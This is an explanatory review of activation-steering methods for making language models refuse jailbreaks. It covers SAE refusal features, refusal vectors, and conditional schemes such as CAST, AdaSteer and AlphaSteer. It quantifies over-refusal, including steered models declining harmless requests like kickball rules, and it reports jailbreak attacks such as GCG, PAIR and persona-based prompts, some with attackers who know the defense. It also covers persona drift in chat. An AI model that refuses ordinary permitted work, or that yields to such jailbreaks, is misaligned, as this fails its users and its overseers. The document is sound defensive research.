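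Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, even in subjects that couldn't plausibly trigger a refusal, such as marketing, which dropped from 89% to 41%. The largest drop was in high school world history, from 81% to 27%, and the smallest was in college mathematics, from 35% to 30%. The model was already near guessing level in college mathematics before steering, so its score had little room to fall, but steering cut its score on the much easier math problems of GSM8K by more than half.

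When O'Brien and colleagues replaced Phi-3 Mini's activations with the SAE's reconstructions without clamping any features, the model scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K, close to the original model. Inserting the SAE therefore does not explain the damage.

### A philosophy feature does as much harm

The losses might come from a conflict between safety and capability, or from strongly amplifying any feature. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 216, which makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy. Asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the steered model attributed them to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". Asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, it brought up Immanuel Kant. Its benchmark scores also fell, in some cases further than with the refusal feature. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the losses are a general limitation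 of feature steering and have no clear link to safety.

In the 250-prompt search, the philosophy feature lowered refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 34%, so the model became less safe as well as less able. This counts against the idea that a model becomes less able because it has become more cautious. But one feature is weak evidence for a general rule, particularly as this one came from the same refusal of the Molotov cocktail request.

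The choice of feature still matters a great deal. Clamping the runner-up refusal feature at the same value of 12 left GSM8K accuracy at 76.9%, compared with 35.6% for the chosen feature, and raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts to 79.1%. Clamping both features at 12 produced the highest refusal rate on those prompts, 98.8%, but the model also refused 90.3% of the safe ones. MMLU accuracy fell to 26.0%, close to chance, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 8.3%.

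In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a chosen refusal feature gave the highest refusal rates on unsafe prompts, while steering with a random feature, a useful further control, brought refusals close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. The rise in refusals therefore depends on choosing the right feature, and steering with the wrong one can remove refusals the model would otherwise have made.

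O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the feature's existing activity instead of clamping it to a fixed value. Multiplying leaves an inactive feature at zero, so it should affect harmless prompts only if the feature is already active on them. Multiplying by 100 raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 21.6% to 32.8% but did not raise refusals of unsafe ones. Multiplying by 500 raised refusals of safe prompts to 74% and cut MMLU to 1.8%, a score so far below chance that the model must have mostly stopped giving valid answers. Feature 22373 must therefore be slightly active on ordinary questions too. By contrast, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found refusal features that were almost inactive on harmless instructions. Multiplying them had little effect there, so the experimenters had to set fixed values to make the models refuse.

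### Gentler settings and a second model

Weak steering can be worthwhile against some attacks. Clamping both refusal features at only 4 reduced the GCG attack's success rate on Phi-3 Mini from 53.8% to 13%. The MMLU score dropped by 3 points, and the GSM8K score rose slightly, from 82.5% to 84.5%. With the features clamped at 6, the attack succeeded 3.3% of the time, and the MMLU score was 7 points below the unsteered model's.

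The same low settings did little against PAIR, another automated attack. Clamping feature 22373 at 4 reduced PAIR's success rate only from 91% to 87%, and clamping it at 6 reduced the rate to 82%. A clamp of 12 cut it to 10%, but at that setting the model fails most GSM8K problems. A developer who tuned the strength against GCG alone would have a model that looks safe and capable but has almost no protection against PAIR.

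O'Brien and colleagues repeated the single-turn tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE they trained the same way. The appendix gives results, again in percentages, for one of the SAE's refusal features over a range of clamp values.

| Clamp value | Unsafe Wild Guard refused | Safe Wild Guard refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| 1.5 | 72.8 | 6.9 | 65.6 | 81.4 |
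| 2.0 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
| 2.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| 3.0 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| 4.0 | 84.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 0.4 |

The tradeoff is fairly good up to a clamp value of 1.5, where refusal of unsafe prompts rises by 13 points, over-refusal rises by about 4 points, and MMLU falls by about 2 points. Raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3.0 adds 2 points of safety but lowers the score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, by 54 points. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* also found that Llama is sensitive to steering and that larger values quickly produce degenerate text.

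Over-refusal gave little warning of this collapse. At a clamp of 2.5, where GSM8K had already lost 18 points, Llama refused 8.0% of the safe XSTest prompts, exactly as many as without steering. (The paper's main results give 60.65% for this figure, which is the GSM8K score copied into the wrong column.)

### A plain refusal vector in three models

None of this depends on using an SAE. Sheng and colleagues added a refusal direction to every prompt as a baseline for their more selective method. They computed it from 720 harmful prompts, as the difference in means between those the model refused and those it answered. Since both sets are harmful, the direction should reflect refusal more than dangerous subject matter.

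The table gives percentages before and after steering. The first row is the average defense success rate over seven attacks, each applied to the same 100 harmful questions.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense success rate | 48.0 → 100 | 20.6 → 100 | 24.7 → 99.4 |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 92.4 → 4.0 | 97.2 → 71.6 | 82.0 → 6.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.0 → 10.4 | 50.0 → 4.5 | 50.0 → 3.5 |
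| GSM8K | 81 → 65 | 96 → 1 | 79 → 0 |
| MATH | 45 → 37 | 67 → 2 | 44 → 0 |

The defense is nearly perfect in all three models, but it harms their capabilities in different ways. Llama refuses almost every safe question that sounds dangerous but still solves most of the math problems it could solve before, so it must refuse much less often on mathematics. Qwen's low AlpacaEval score fits the earlier suspicion that it fails more by answering badly than by refusing. When a user asked Qwen to explain the rules of kickball, it declined, then rambled about whether the user had named a game. Gemma loses nearly all its capability, and its scores alone don't show how much of that loss comes from refusals.

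These results cover only one setting per model, and weaker steering would have reduced capability less. The perfect defense score also needs qualifying, because the judge could label a response only as a rejection or a jailbreak. In one printed example, the steered Llama answered an encoded harmful request with encoded gibberish. Its defense success rate against that attack was 100%, so if the example came from the test set, the gibberish counted as a rejection.

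Attackers can also adapt. When Sheng and colleagues ran the GCG attack with full access to the steered Llama, the defense success rate was 79.5%, 22 points higher than the unsteered model's 57.5% under the same attack. In the main results, the same vector raised the rate against GCG by 42 points, from 58% to 100%.

### Would another direction do better?

If the problem is the choice of refusal direction, a different one might separate harmful prompts from harmless ones more cleanly. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of professional advice, of requests too vague to answer and of requests that treat the model as human. The directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

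Researchers steered three models along each of several refusal directions and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each set. At the reported steering strengths, most directions raised both refusal rates to nearly 100%. Gemma 2 9B, for example, refused every prompt when steered along the hate speech direction. The choice of direction changed the wording of the refusals, which ranged from legal warnings to reminders that the model is not a person, but hardly affected which prompts the model refused.

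Directions built from SAE features did only a little better. At the largest gap Joad and colleagues found in Gemma, the model refused 96% of harmful prompts and 84% of harmless ones. In Llama, one of these directions made the model refuse more of the harmless prompts (98%) than the harmful ones (59%). The unsteered models already refused half of the harmless prompts, so this test set is harder than normal use. Still, these results suggest that looking for a better refusal direction will not by itself solve over-refusal.

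Amplification also requires a model that already refuses some requests. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method of O'Brien and colleagues to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model without chat training that rarely refuses anything. Their 900 test prompts hide harmful requests inside plausible tasks, and they revised the prompts until this model answered about 90% of them harmfully. Steering cut harmful answers from 90.3% to 65.0%, but mostly because it broke the model. Collapsed, meaningless output rose from 0.3% to 19.0%, while coherent refusals fell from 3.7% to 2.3%. Despite this damage, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell only from 50% to 48%.

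Ding and colleagues got much better results when they also identified, for each prompt, the features that supported the harmful answer and switched them off. Harmful answers fell to 26.3%, coherent refusals rose to 63.7%, and only 2.7% of outputs collapsed. Applying this stronger steering to every prompt lowered the MMLU-Pro score to 45.4% and the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 40.0% to 35.1%.

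### A million prompts

Refusal rates on test sets understate the cost of steering every prompt, because harmful and harmless prompts appear there in similar numbers. In ordinary use, harmless prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its model behaves like Phi-3 Mini on Wild Guard. The effect of clamping at 10 is then

- harmful prompts: (90.65% − 58.33%) × 1,000 ≈ 323 more refused
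- harmless prompts: (40.63% − 6.03%) × 999,000 ≈ 346,000 more refused

The service refuses about 1,070 more harmless prompts for each additional harmful one it stops. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 stops another 54 harmful prompts but refuses another 277,000 harmless ones, or more than 5,000 for each harmful prompt stopped. Even at the mild setting of 1.5, Llama refuses about 290 harmless prompts for each harmful one it stops.

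Ordinary prompts would be refused less often than this, because Wild Guard's safe prompts are deliberately hard and many of them imitate the style of jailbreaks. Most real prompts look more like benchmark questions. The steered Phi-3 Mini refused none of those, but it answered more of them wrongly than it did without steering. If the harmless prompts were all grade-school math problems, clamping at 10 would produce no additional refusals but about 125,000 additional wrong answers.

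Whether this trade is acceptable depends on how bad the harmful answers are. A developer might accept a thousand needless refusals to prevent one answer that helps someone build a weapon, but would be unlikely to accept them to prevent one rude joke. Over-refusal rose by 34.6 percentage points on Wild Guard. It could rise by only about 0.3 points if the developer wanted no more than ten harmless refusals for each additional harmful prompt stopped, with the same 323 additional harmful prompts stopped.

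## Can steering act on harmful prompts and leave the rest alone?

Steering can mostly do this, at least on the prompts researchers have tried. The best selective methods stop about nine in ten jailbreaks in mid-sized open models and barely change scores on ordinary tasks. Their effect on unfamiliar harmless prompts is much less certain, as is their resistance to attackers who know about the defense.

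Plain steering adds the same vector, λr, to the activation h on every prompt. To limit the effect on harmless prompts, a developer can remove the part of r that causes false refusals, or make the added vector depend on h. The simplest way to make it depend on h is to switch steering on or off for each prompt. Varying the strength λ with the prompt gives finer control, and a matrix can compute a separate vector for each activation.

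### Cleaning the direction

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, wanted to reduce over-refusal in models that refuse too readily. Later papers call their method Surgical. It uses 128 harmful prompts, 128 harmless ones, and 128 pseudo-harmful ones, which are harmless but sound dangerous enough to make the model refuse. From these it computes two differences in means:

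v = average on harmful prompts − average on harmless prompts

w = average on pseudo-harmful prompts − average on harmless prompts

One direction in the model's activations represents true refusal, which is refusing harmful prompts. Another represents false refusal, which is refusing harmless prompts that look harmful. Removing the false-refusal direction should stop the false refusals, but the two directions overlap, so removing it also weakens true refusal. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, removing it raised the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the model answered from 14.8% to 100%, and it also raised the share of harmful prompts answered from 2.3% to 46.1%.

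Wang and colleagues therefore first subtract the part of w that lies along v. With v̂ for v scaled to length 1, the cleaned direction is

w′ = w − (v̂ · w) v̂

Suppose the true-refusal direction is v̂ = (1, 0) and w = (3, 4). Subtracting w's component along v̂ leaves w′ = (0, 4). The method removes the component along w′ from every activation, so (2, 5) becomes (2, 0), and its component along v̂ is still 2. In the same Llama model, removing w′ raised the share of pseudo-harmful prompts answered to 65.6%, while the share of harmful prompts answered rose only to 3.1%. When asked how to "kill the lights" in a room, the original model refused, while the altered model suggested finding the switch.

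MMLU scores changed by at most 0.8 points in the five models that Wang and colleagues tested. The benefit varied more, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 still refused most pseudo-harmful prompts, although the share it answered rose from 4.7% to 30.5%. The share of harmful prompts that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered rose from 3.1% to 6.1%.

Jailbreak Antidote, which Shen and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to stop jailbreaks. As Sheng and colleagues describe it, the method finds a safety direction with PCA and makes it sparse by setting many of its coordinates to zero, so that steering changes fewer of the model's activations. Like Surgical, it makes the same kind of change on every prompt. A harmless prompt is unaffected only if the model's handling of it doesn't depend on the steering direction.

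### A switch that the prompt sets off

CAST, the conditional method that failed on mathematics in the comparison by Sheng and colleagues, comes from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. It needs a refusal vector and also a condition vector c, which serves only to recognize harmful prompts. The steps are:

1. Generate 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 kinds of harm, and pair each with an ordinary instruction.
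2. Average the activations over all tokens of each prompt, and compute c at each layer with PCA, after subtracting each pair's midpoint.
3. Search for the layer, the threshold θ and the side of the threshold that best separate the two sets.
4. For a new prompt, compute the score s below. If it falls on the harmful side of θ, add the refusal vector at the chosen layers for the rest of the answer.

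The score is the cosine similarity between the activation h and its projection onto c:

s = |c · h| / (|c| × |h|)

The absolute value appears because the projection of h always points to the same side as h. With c = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6. (In practice Lee and colleagues also apply a squashing function to the projection, which changes the exact values.)

In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with little safety training, the search chose layer 7 and marked prompts as harmful when s was below 0.048, meaning they had almost no component along c. This seems a risky way to recognize harm, because an unfamiliar harmless prompt may also have almost none.

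Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used for fitting. The table gives the refusal rates, in percent, before and after steering.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

For the imagined service with a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, these rates mean between 22 and 49 additional refusals of harmless prompts for each additional harmful prompt stopped. Clamping Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature on every prompt led to about 1,070. This test is easier than the Phi-3 Mini one, though, because its harmful prompts are not disguised by jailbreaks and its harmless ones come from Alpaca, the same collection of simple instructions that supplied the harmless examples for c.

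Part of the remaining loss in capability may come from how developers choose the threshold. Lee and colleagues maximize the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the test flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) and *PatchBench* (2026) do the same when they run CAST. On a balanced set of prompts, a few false alarms hardly lower F1. But where one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the same rate of false alarms would produce far more false alarms than correct ones, so a developer should set a stricter threshold than the one that maximizes F1 on a balanced set.

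The switch can also apply narrower rules. Lee and colleagues built condition vectors for five subjects, including hate speech, legal opinions and health, and combined them into rules such as refusing hate speech or legal questions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one subject. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are more similar to the other subjects.

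Conditional steering protects little if it rarely turns on, however strong the steering is. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a rival method, used CAST to reduce toxic text. In the smallest Gemma 2, steering often stayed off, so toxicity fell only a little and capability was unharmed. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, CAST lowered MMLU scores and made the text less fluent. *C-ΔΘ* adds that the standard implementation checks only the prompt, so it can't react to harm that first appears in the answer.

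### A strength that varies with the prompt

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, adjust the strength continuously, using two measurements of each prompt. Both start from m, the average activation on harmful prompts that the model answers. The refusal direction a runs from m to the average on harmful prompts that the model refuses. The harmfulness direction b runs from m to the average on benign prompts that the model answers, so in spite of its name it points toward harmlessness. The position of an activation along each direction is

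p = (h − m) · a

q = (h − m) · b

Each position sets a strength through a straight line:

λ₁ = k₁p + c₁

λ₂ = k₂q + c₂

The steered activation is then h′ = h + λ₁a + λ₂u, where u is a vector that makes the model more likely to answer. To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues take harmful prompts that the model answers and record how strong a push makes it refuse each one. For the second line, they take benign prompts that the model wrongly refuses and record the push that makes it answer. They then adjust both lines on a validation set that includes a few jailbreaks.

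The averages for Llama-3.1-8B show why one measurement would not be enough. The AutoDAN and GCG rows are for attacks, and the other two are for harmless prompts.

| Prompts | Position along a | Push toward refusal (λ₁) | Position along b | Push toward answering (λ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| GCG | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
| XSTest, safe | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |
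| AlpacaEval | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |

Ordinary AlpacaEval requests would get a slightly stronger push toward refusal than GCG prompts if steering used only the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction distinguishes the two groups, and the AlpacaEval requests get a much larger push toward answering.

The paper's formula for u, (a · b)a, is a multiple of the refusal direction. If the formula is printed correctly, both pushes run along the same line and can partly cancel, and b is used only to measure the prompt.

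AdaSteer raised the average defense success rate over seven attacks from 41% to 92% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 30% to 86% in Gemma-2-9B, and from 38% to 92% in Llama-3.1-8B, though the seven scores printed for the unsteered Llama model average 45%, not 38%. On two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the share answered rose from 94% to 98% in Llama and from 86% to 93% in Gemma, but fell from 95% to 91% in Qwen. AlpacaEval scores stayed between 48% and 50%, where 50% means no change. The main experiments did not test mathematics or knowledge.

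Removing the push toward answering hardly changed the defense, but Llama then answered only 74% of harmless prompts, down from 98%, and Gemma's AlpacaEval score fell from 48% to 33%. Most of the selectivity therefore comes from canceling an unwanted push toward refusal. This requires the two lines to be accurate for every kind of harmless prompt, so a method that never makes the unwanted push would have an advantage.

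### A matrix that maps benign activations to zero

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, is designed to do this. It replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes a vector from the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

The aim is to leave the activation h unchanged (Δh = 0) on benign prompts and add the refusal direction r to it (Δh = r) on harmful ones.

The first condition becomes ΔH_b = 0, where the columns of the matrix H_b are the activations of many benign prompts. Every row of Δ must then be at right angles to every one of these activations. The vectors x with this property, xᵀH_b = 0, form the null space of H_b.

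H_b has one column for each of thousands of prompts, so it is easier to work with H_bH_bᵀ, whose size depends only on the length of an activation. The two matrices have the same left null space. If xᵀH_b = 0, then xᵀH_bH_bᵀ = 0. Conversely, if xᵀH_bH_bᵀ = 0, multiplying by x on the right gives |H_bᵀx|² = 0, so xᵀH_b = 0.

The eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ with eigenvalue zero span this null space. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and let

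P = UUᵀ

Multiplying an activation by P removes the part in the span of the benign sample, so PH_b = 0. If Δ = WP, then ΔH_b = WPH_b = 0 for any W.

This leaves W free to handle harmful prompts. Let H_m hold their activations, and let R be a matrix with r in every column. Sheng and colleagues choose W to minimize

|WPH_m − R|² + α|WP|²

The second term keeps the matrix small, to prevent overfitting. Write X for PH_m. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

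(WX − R)Xᵀ + αWPPᵀ = 0

and solving for W gives

W = RXᵀ(XXᵀ + αPPᵀ)⁺

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also exists for matrices like P that send some vectors to zero. The solution requires no gradient descent, and Sheng and colleagues computed it for Llama-3.1-8B in 90 seconds.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the benign activations all lie along (1, 0), the only harmful activation is (1, 2), and α is zero.

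- H_bH_bᵀ has eigenvalue zero for the vector (0, 1), so P keeps the second coordinate and deletes the first.
- X is P applied to (1, 2), which is (0, 2).
- XXᵀ has a 4 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere, and its pseudoinverse has 1/4 there.
- Δh therefore equals r times half the second coordinate of h.

The harmful activation (1, 2) gets a push of r. A benign prompt outside the sample, at (2, 0), gets no push because it lies in the sample's span. But a new kind of benign prompt at (2, 1) gets half of r, since none of the benign examples had a nonzero second coordinate. Because Δ is linear, a prompt at (1, −2) would get −r, which pushes it away from refusal.

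So AlphaSteer leaves a harmless prompt alone only to the extent that the prompt's activation lies in the span of the benign sample. Sheng and colleagues measure this as the share of the activation's squared length that lies in that span, which is 4/5 for the prompt at (2, 1). For their benign test prompts in Llama, the share was between 96% and 99% at every layer.

The benign set had about 14,000 prompts, including 900 competition math problems. With only 3,000 prompts, Llama's average over the four utility tests fell from 67.3 to 52.9. Leaving out the math problems did much less damage, lowering GSM8K and MATH scores by at most four points in any of the three models. The remaining prompts must therefore have covered most of what mathematics requires.

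In real models, the eigenvalues get very small but are rarely exactly zero, so the developer has to decide how many to treat as zero. Sheng and colleagues chose the smallest 60%. Raising the share from 10% to 99% increased Llama's defense success rate from 82% to 99% but lowered its average utility score from 67.4 to 42.1. There is still a tradeoff, but over a useful range of shares, safety can increase with little loss of capability.

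### How the methods compare

Sheng and colleagues tested three of the four designs, leaving out AdaSteer, on three models, using seven attack families built on the same 100 harmful questions. They also tested circuit breakers, a 2024 method that trains a small addition to the weights to disrupt the activations behind harmful answers. In the table, the first number is the average defense success rate and the second is utility, the average score on XSTest, AlpacaEval, MATH and GSM8K.

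| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.9 / 64.0 | 47.1 / 63.9 | 43.9 / 53.4 |
| Surgical | 82.8 / 59.3 | 80.3 / 53.5 | 42.1 / 59.2 |
| CAST | 80.6 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 84.4 / 43.6 | 86.6 / 33.9 | 70.1 / 58.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

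(Some averages don't match the individual scores. For Gemma, the seven scores average 30 with Jailbreak Antidote and 34 with Surgical.)

AlphaSteer defends almost as well as the unrestricted refusal vector, which is near-perfect, and its utility stays within two points of the unsteered model. None of the attack families in the test were in its training data, so the defense carries over to new attacks. Its weakest defense result is 63%, against the Cipher attack on Llama. Each math benchmark used 100 questions, too few to rule out a loss of a few points.

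Circuit breakers defend about as well as the other baselines, but they lower the GSM8K score from 81% to 48% in Llama and from 96% to 17% in Qwen. In Gemma, the score falls only from 79% to 73%.

The CAST scores are the most surprising. When Sheng and colleagues examined CAST's switch in Llama, most math problems fell on the side that triggers refusal. A model would have to refuse nearly every problem to score exactly zero, but Llama with the same switch still answered 90% of the safe XSTest questions. A developer who tested some math problems would have noticed the fault and could have refitted the switch with more of them among the harmless examples. CAST's original setup drew its harmless examples at random from Alpaca, whereas Sheng and colleagues deliberately added math problems to AlphaSteer's benign sample. The score of zero is good evidence that a threshold can fail badly on a whole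 class of harmless prompts, but weaker evidence that a carefully fitted threshold would fail this way.

It also matters that this comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method. For example, Wang and colleagues designed Surgical to reduce refusals, and removing a direction tied to refusal would not by itself stop jailbreaks, so the version in the table presumably also adds a refusal vector.

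Zhao and colleagues tested Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical and CAST on the same three models as Sheng and colleagues, and six of their seven attack families are the same, but the scores are very different. CAST averages 34% on Gemma in Zhao's paper and 73% in Sheng's. Against the ReNeLLM attack on Qwen, it scores 1% in one paper and 100% in the other. Even the unsteered Qwen resists the AIM attack 92% of the time in one and 25% in the other, so the attack prompts or the settings must differ. The two papers share three authors, and each reports the best results for its own method. A method's gain over the unsteered model in the same paper is more trustworthy than its lead over a rival. *PatchBench* tests a switch more fairly, by giving CAST and always-on steering the same refusal vector and strength.

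The margins also depend on which model judges the answers. Sheng and colleagues rescored the Llama answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. AlphaSteer still came first, at 99%, but Jailbreak Antidote rose from 77% to 94%. This cut AlphaSteer's lead over the next best method from about 8 points to 5. Circuit breakers fell from 84% to 74%. The unsteered model's score against Cipher went from 0% to 100%, because GPT-4o counts an answer as a jailbreak unless the model refuses, while Llama Guard passes anything that looks harmless.

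### What does steering add to a good detector?

All the methods that vary the steering strength contain some kind of detector. In an appendix to their Phi-3 Mini study, O'Brien and colleagues used a separate classifier, released with the Wild Guard dataset, to check each prompt first. If the classifier labels the prompt unsafe, the model runs with the refusal feature clamped at 12. Otherwise it runs unmodified.

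| Measure | Unsteered | Always steered | Steered if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3 | 96.0 | 85.9 |
| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0 | 68.4 | 9.1 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6 | 45.6 | 22.0 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 36.0 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 35.6 | 84.7 |

Steering only the prompts that the classifier flags preserves nearly three-quarters of the safety gain and avoids most of the damage. In the service with a million prompts, the model refuses about 111 more harmless prompts for each additional harmful prompt stopped, compared with about 1,650 under constant steering at this clamp. The MMLU score still drops by 2.6 points. If steering lowers accuracy on flagged questions by the usual amount, the classifier flagged about 8% of the questions in this ordinary knowledge test.

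These conditions favor the classifier, because the prompts came from the dataset it was trained on and it also labeled which answers counted as refusals. It has 7 billion parameters, which makes it larger than Phi-3 Mini.

Once the classifier has flagged a prompt, the service could return a fixed refusal instead of steering the model. Blocking would refuse at least as many unsafe prompts as gated steering, because it would also refuse the flagged prompts that the steered model answers. Steering might help with safe prompts that the classifier flags by mistake, since the steered model would still answer some of them. But at a clamp of 12 it refuses two-thirds of safe prompts and gets most MMLU questions wrong, so this benefit is small. O'Brien and colleagues did not compare gated steering with blocking.

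It seems more promising to steer only when the classifier is unsure. Mild steering could make the model more likely to refuse a doubtful request without forcing it to, which a fixed refusal can't do. AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and activation capping already adjust the steering strength in this way. Activation capping changes an activation only when its component along a direction falls below a minimum. None of the three methods needs a second model. AlphaSteer adds one matrix multiplication at each steered layer, which is negligible next to the model's own computation.

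A method that distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones well enough to steer selectively could also be used to block the harmful ones. In AlphaSteer, the length of Δh is much greater for harmful prompts than for benign ones, and Sheng and colleagues choose the layers by how well this length separates the two. A threshold on the length would detect harmful prompts with little extra compute. To test whether steering adds anything beyond detection, AlphaSteer could be compared with a model that returns a fixed refusal above that threshold. If the two did equally well, the benefit would come from detecting harmful prompts, and steering would be one of several ways to respond to them.

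### Attackers who know about the defense

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed to defeat steering. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, prepared their GCG prompts against Phi-3 Mini with steering off, which may partly explain why gentle clamping stopped so many of them. The main experiments on CAST and AdaSteer include no attacker who knew about the defense.

Sheng and colleagues did run one such test, the GCG attack with full access to the steered Llama. After 200 optimization steps, the defense success rate was 79.5% for the plain refusal vector and 95.5% for AlphaSteer. AlphaSteer scored 97% against GCG in the main comparison, so the attacker gained very little from knowing the defense. This is encouraging, but it is one attack on one model with a fairly short search.

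Some attacks take much stronger steering to block than others. Against AdvPrompter, AlphaSteer's defense success rate on Llama was already 99% at a strength of 0.1. Against three of the four versions of FlipAttack, it was 0%, 2% and 15% at a strength of 0.4. It rose to 18%, 49% and 88% at 0.45, and to 84%, 99% and 100% at 0.5, the value Sheng and colleagues use. Other attacks may require a strength above 0.5.

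O'Brien and colleagues point out that jailbreaks can also fool the classifier that decides which prompts to steer. If a harmful prompt gets past their classifier, Phi-3 Mini processes it without steering.

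## Does steering towards honesty or the assistant's usual character cost less?

Steering towards honesty or the assistant's usual character often reduces capability less than steering towards refusal, but mostly because of how developers apply these directions. The methods that reduce capability least change an activation only when it falls below a threshold. When researchers push along one of these directions at every token, the model can lose about as much capability as it does with a refusal direction.

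### The Assistant Axis

Training teaches a chat model to play one character by default, a helpful assistant, but the model can still play others. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates the assistant from the other characters. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, the steps are:

1. Write five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. Have the model answer 240 questions under each prompt, which gives 1,200 answers per role.
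2. Use a judge model to discard the answers that don't express the role.
3. For each role, average the activations over all tokens of the remaining answers.
4. Collect another 1,200 answers from the model as its ordinary self, and average those activations too.
5. Subtract the mean of the role averages from the assistant's average.

The result is the Assistant Axis:

v = average activation as the default assistant − mean of the averages for role-played characters

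The Assistant Axis is a difference in means, like most refusal directions, but neither set of examples is about harmful requests or refusals. When Lu and colleagues applied PCA to the role averages alone, the main direction of variation ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default assistant close to the evaluators and consultants. At the middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis in all three models, so the axis isn't an artifact of the contrast the researchers chose.

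The test of whether the axis affects safety used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which instruct the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Depending on the model, these produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. The same questions without the character produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time.

Plain steering toward the assistant made harmful answers much rarer, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The model usually still answered, but with harmless advice. For example, one prompt told Qwen to play a business owner who evades taxes, then asked for ways to reduce overhead costs. The unsteered model recommended tax evasion, and the steered one suggested negotiating better contracts with suppliers. The question is harmless, so the model only has to drop the character to give a safe answer. That wouldn't be enough if the request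 itself were harmful.

Some of the redirected answers are only partly better. Llama, playing a scientist who rejects contrary evidence, explained how to design an experiment that would confirm a hypothesis. With steering, it no longer suggested cherry-picking participants, but its experiment was still designed to prove the hypothesis.

### How conversations pull a model out of character

A model can also leave its usual character when nobody is attacking it, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects, and tracked the average projection of the answers onto the axis. The tested models mostly stayed within the assistant's range in coding and writing conversations, but all three moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

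The drift depends more on what the user has just written than on how long the conversation has lasted. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model in its usual character, while emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice drew it away. After a jailbreak put Qwen in the role of an insider-trading broker, enough ordinary questions about investing brought it back, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

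Models may be less stable in coding sessions than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long sessions in which a model works as a coding agent, tested 23 models from 10 organizations and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Compacting the session's history did not reliably undo the drift. Both findings could be right, because these sessions are much longer than 15 turns and the benchmark scores written answers, not activations.

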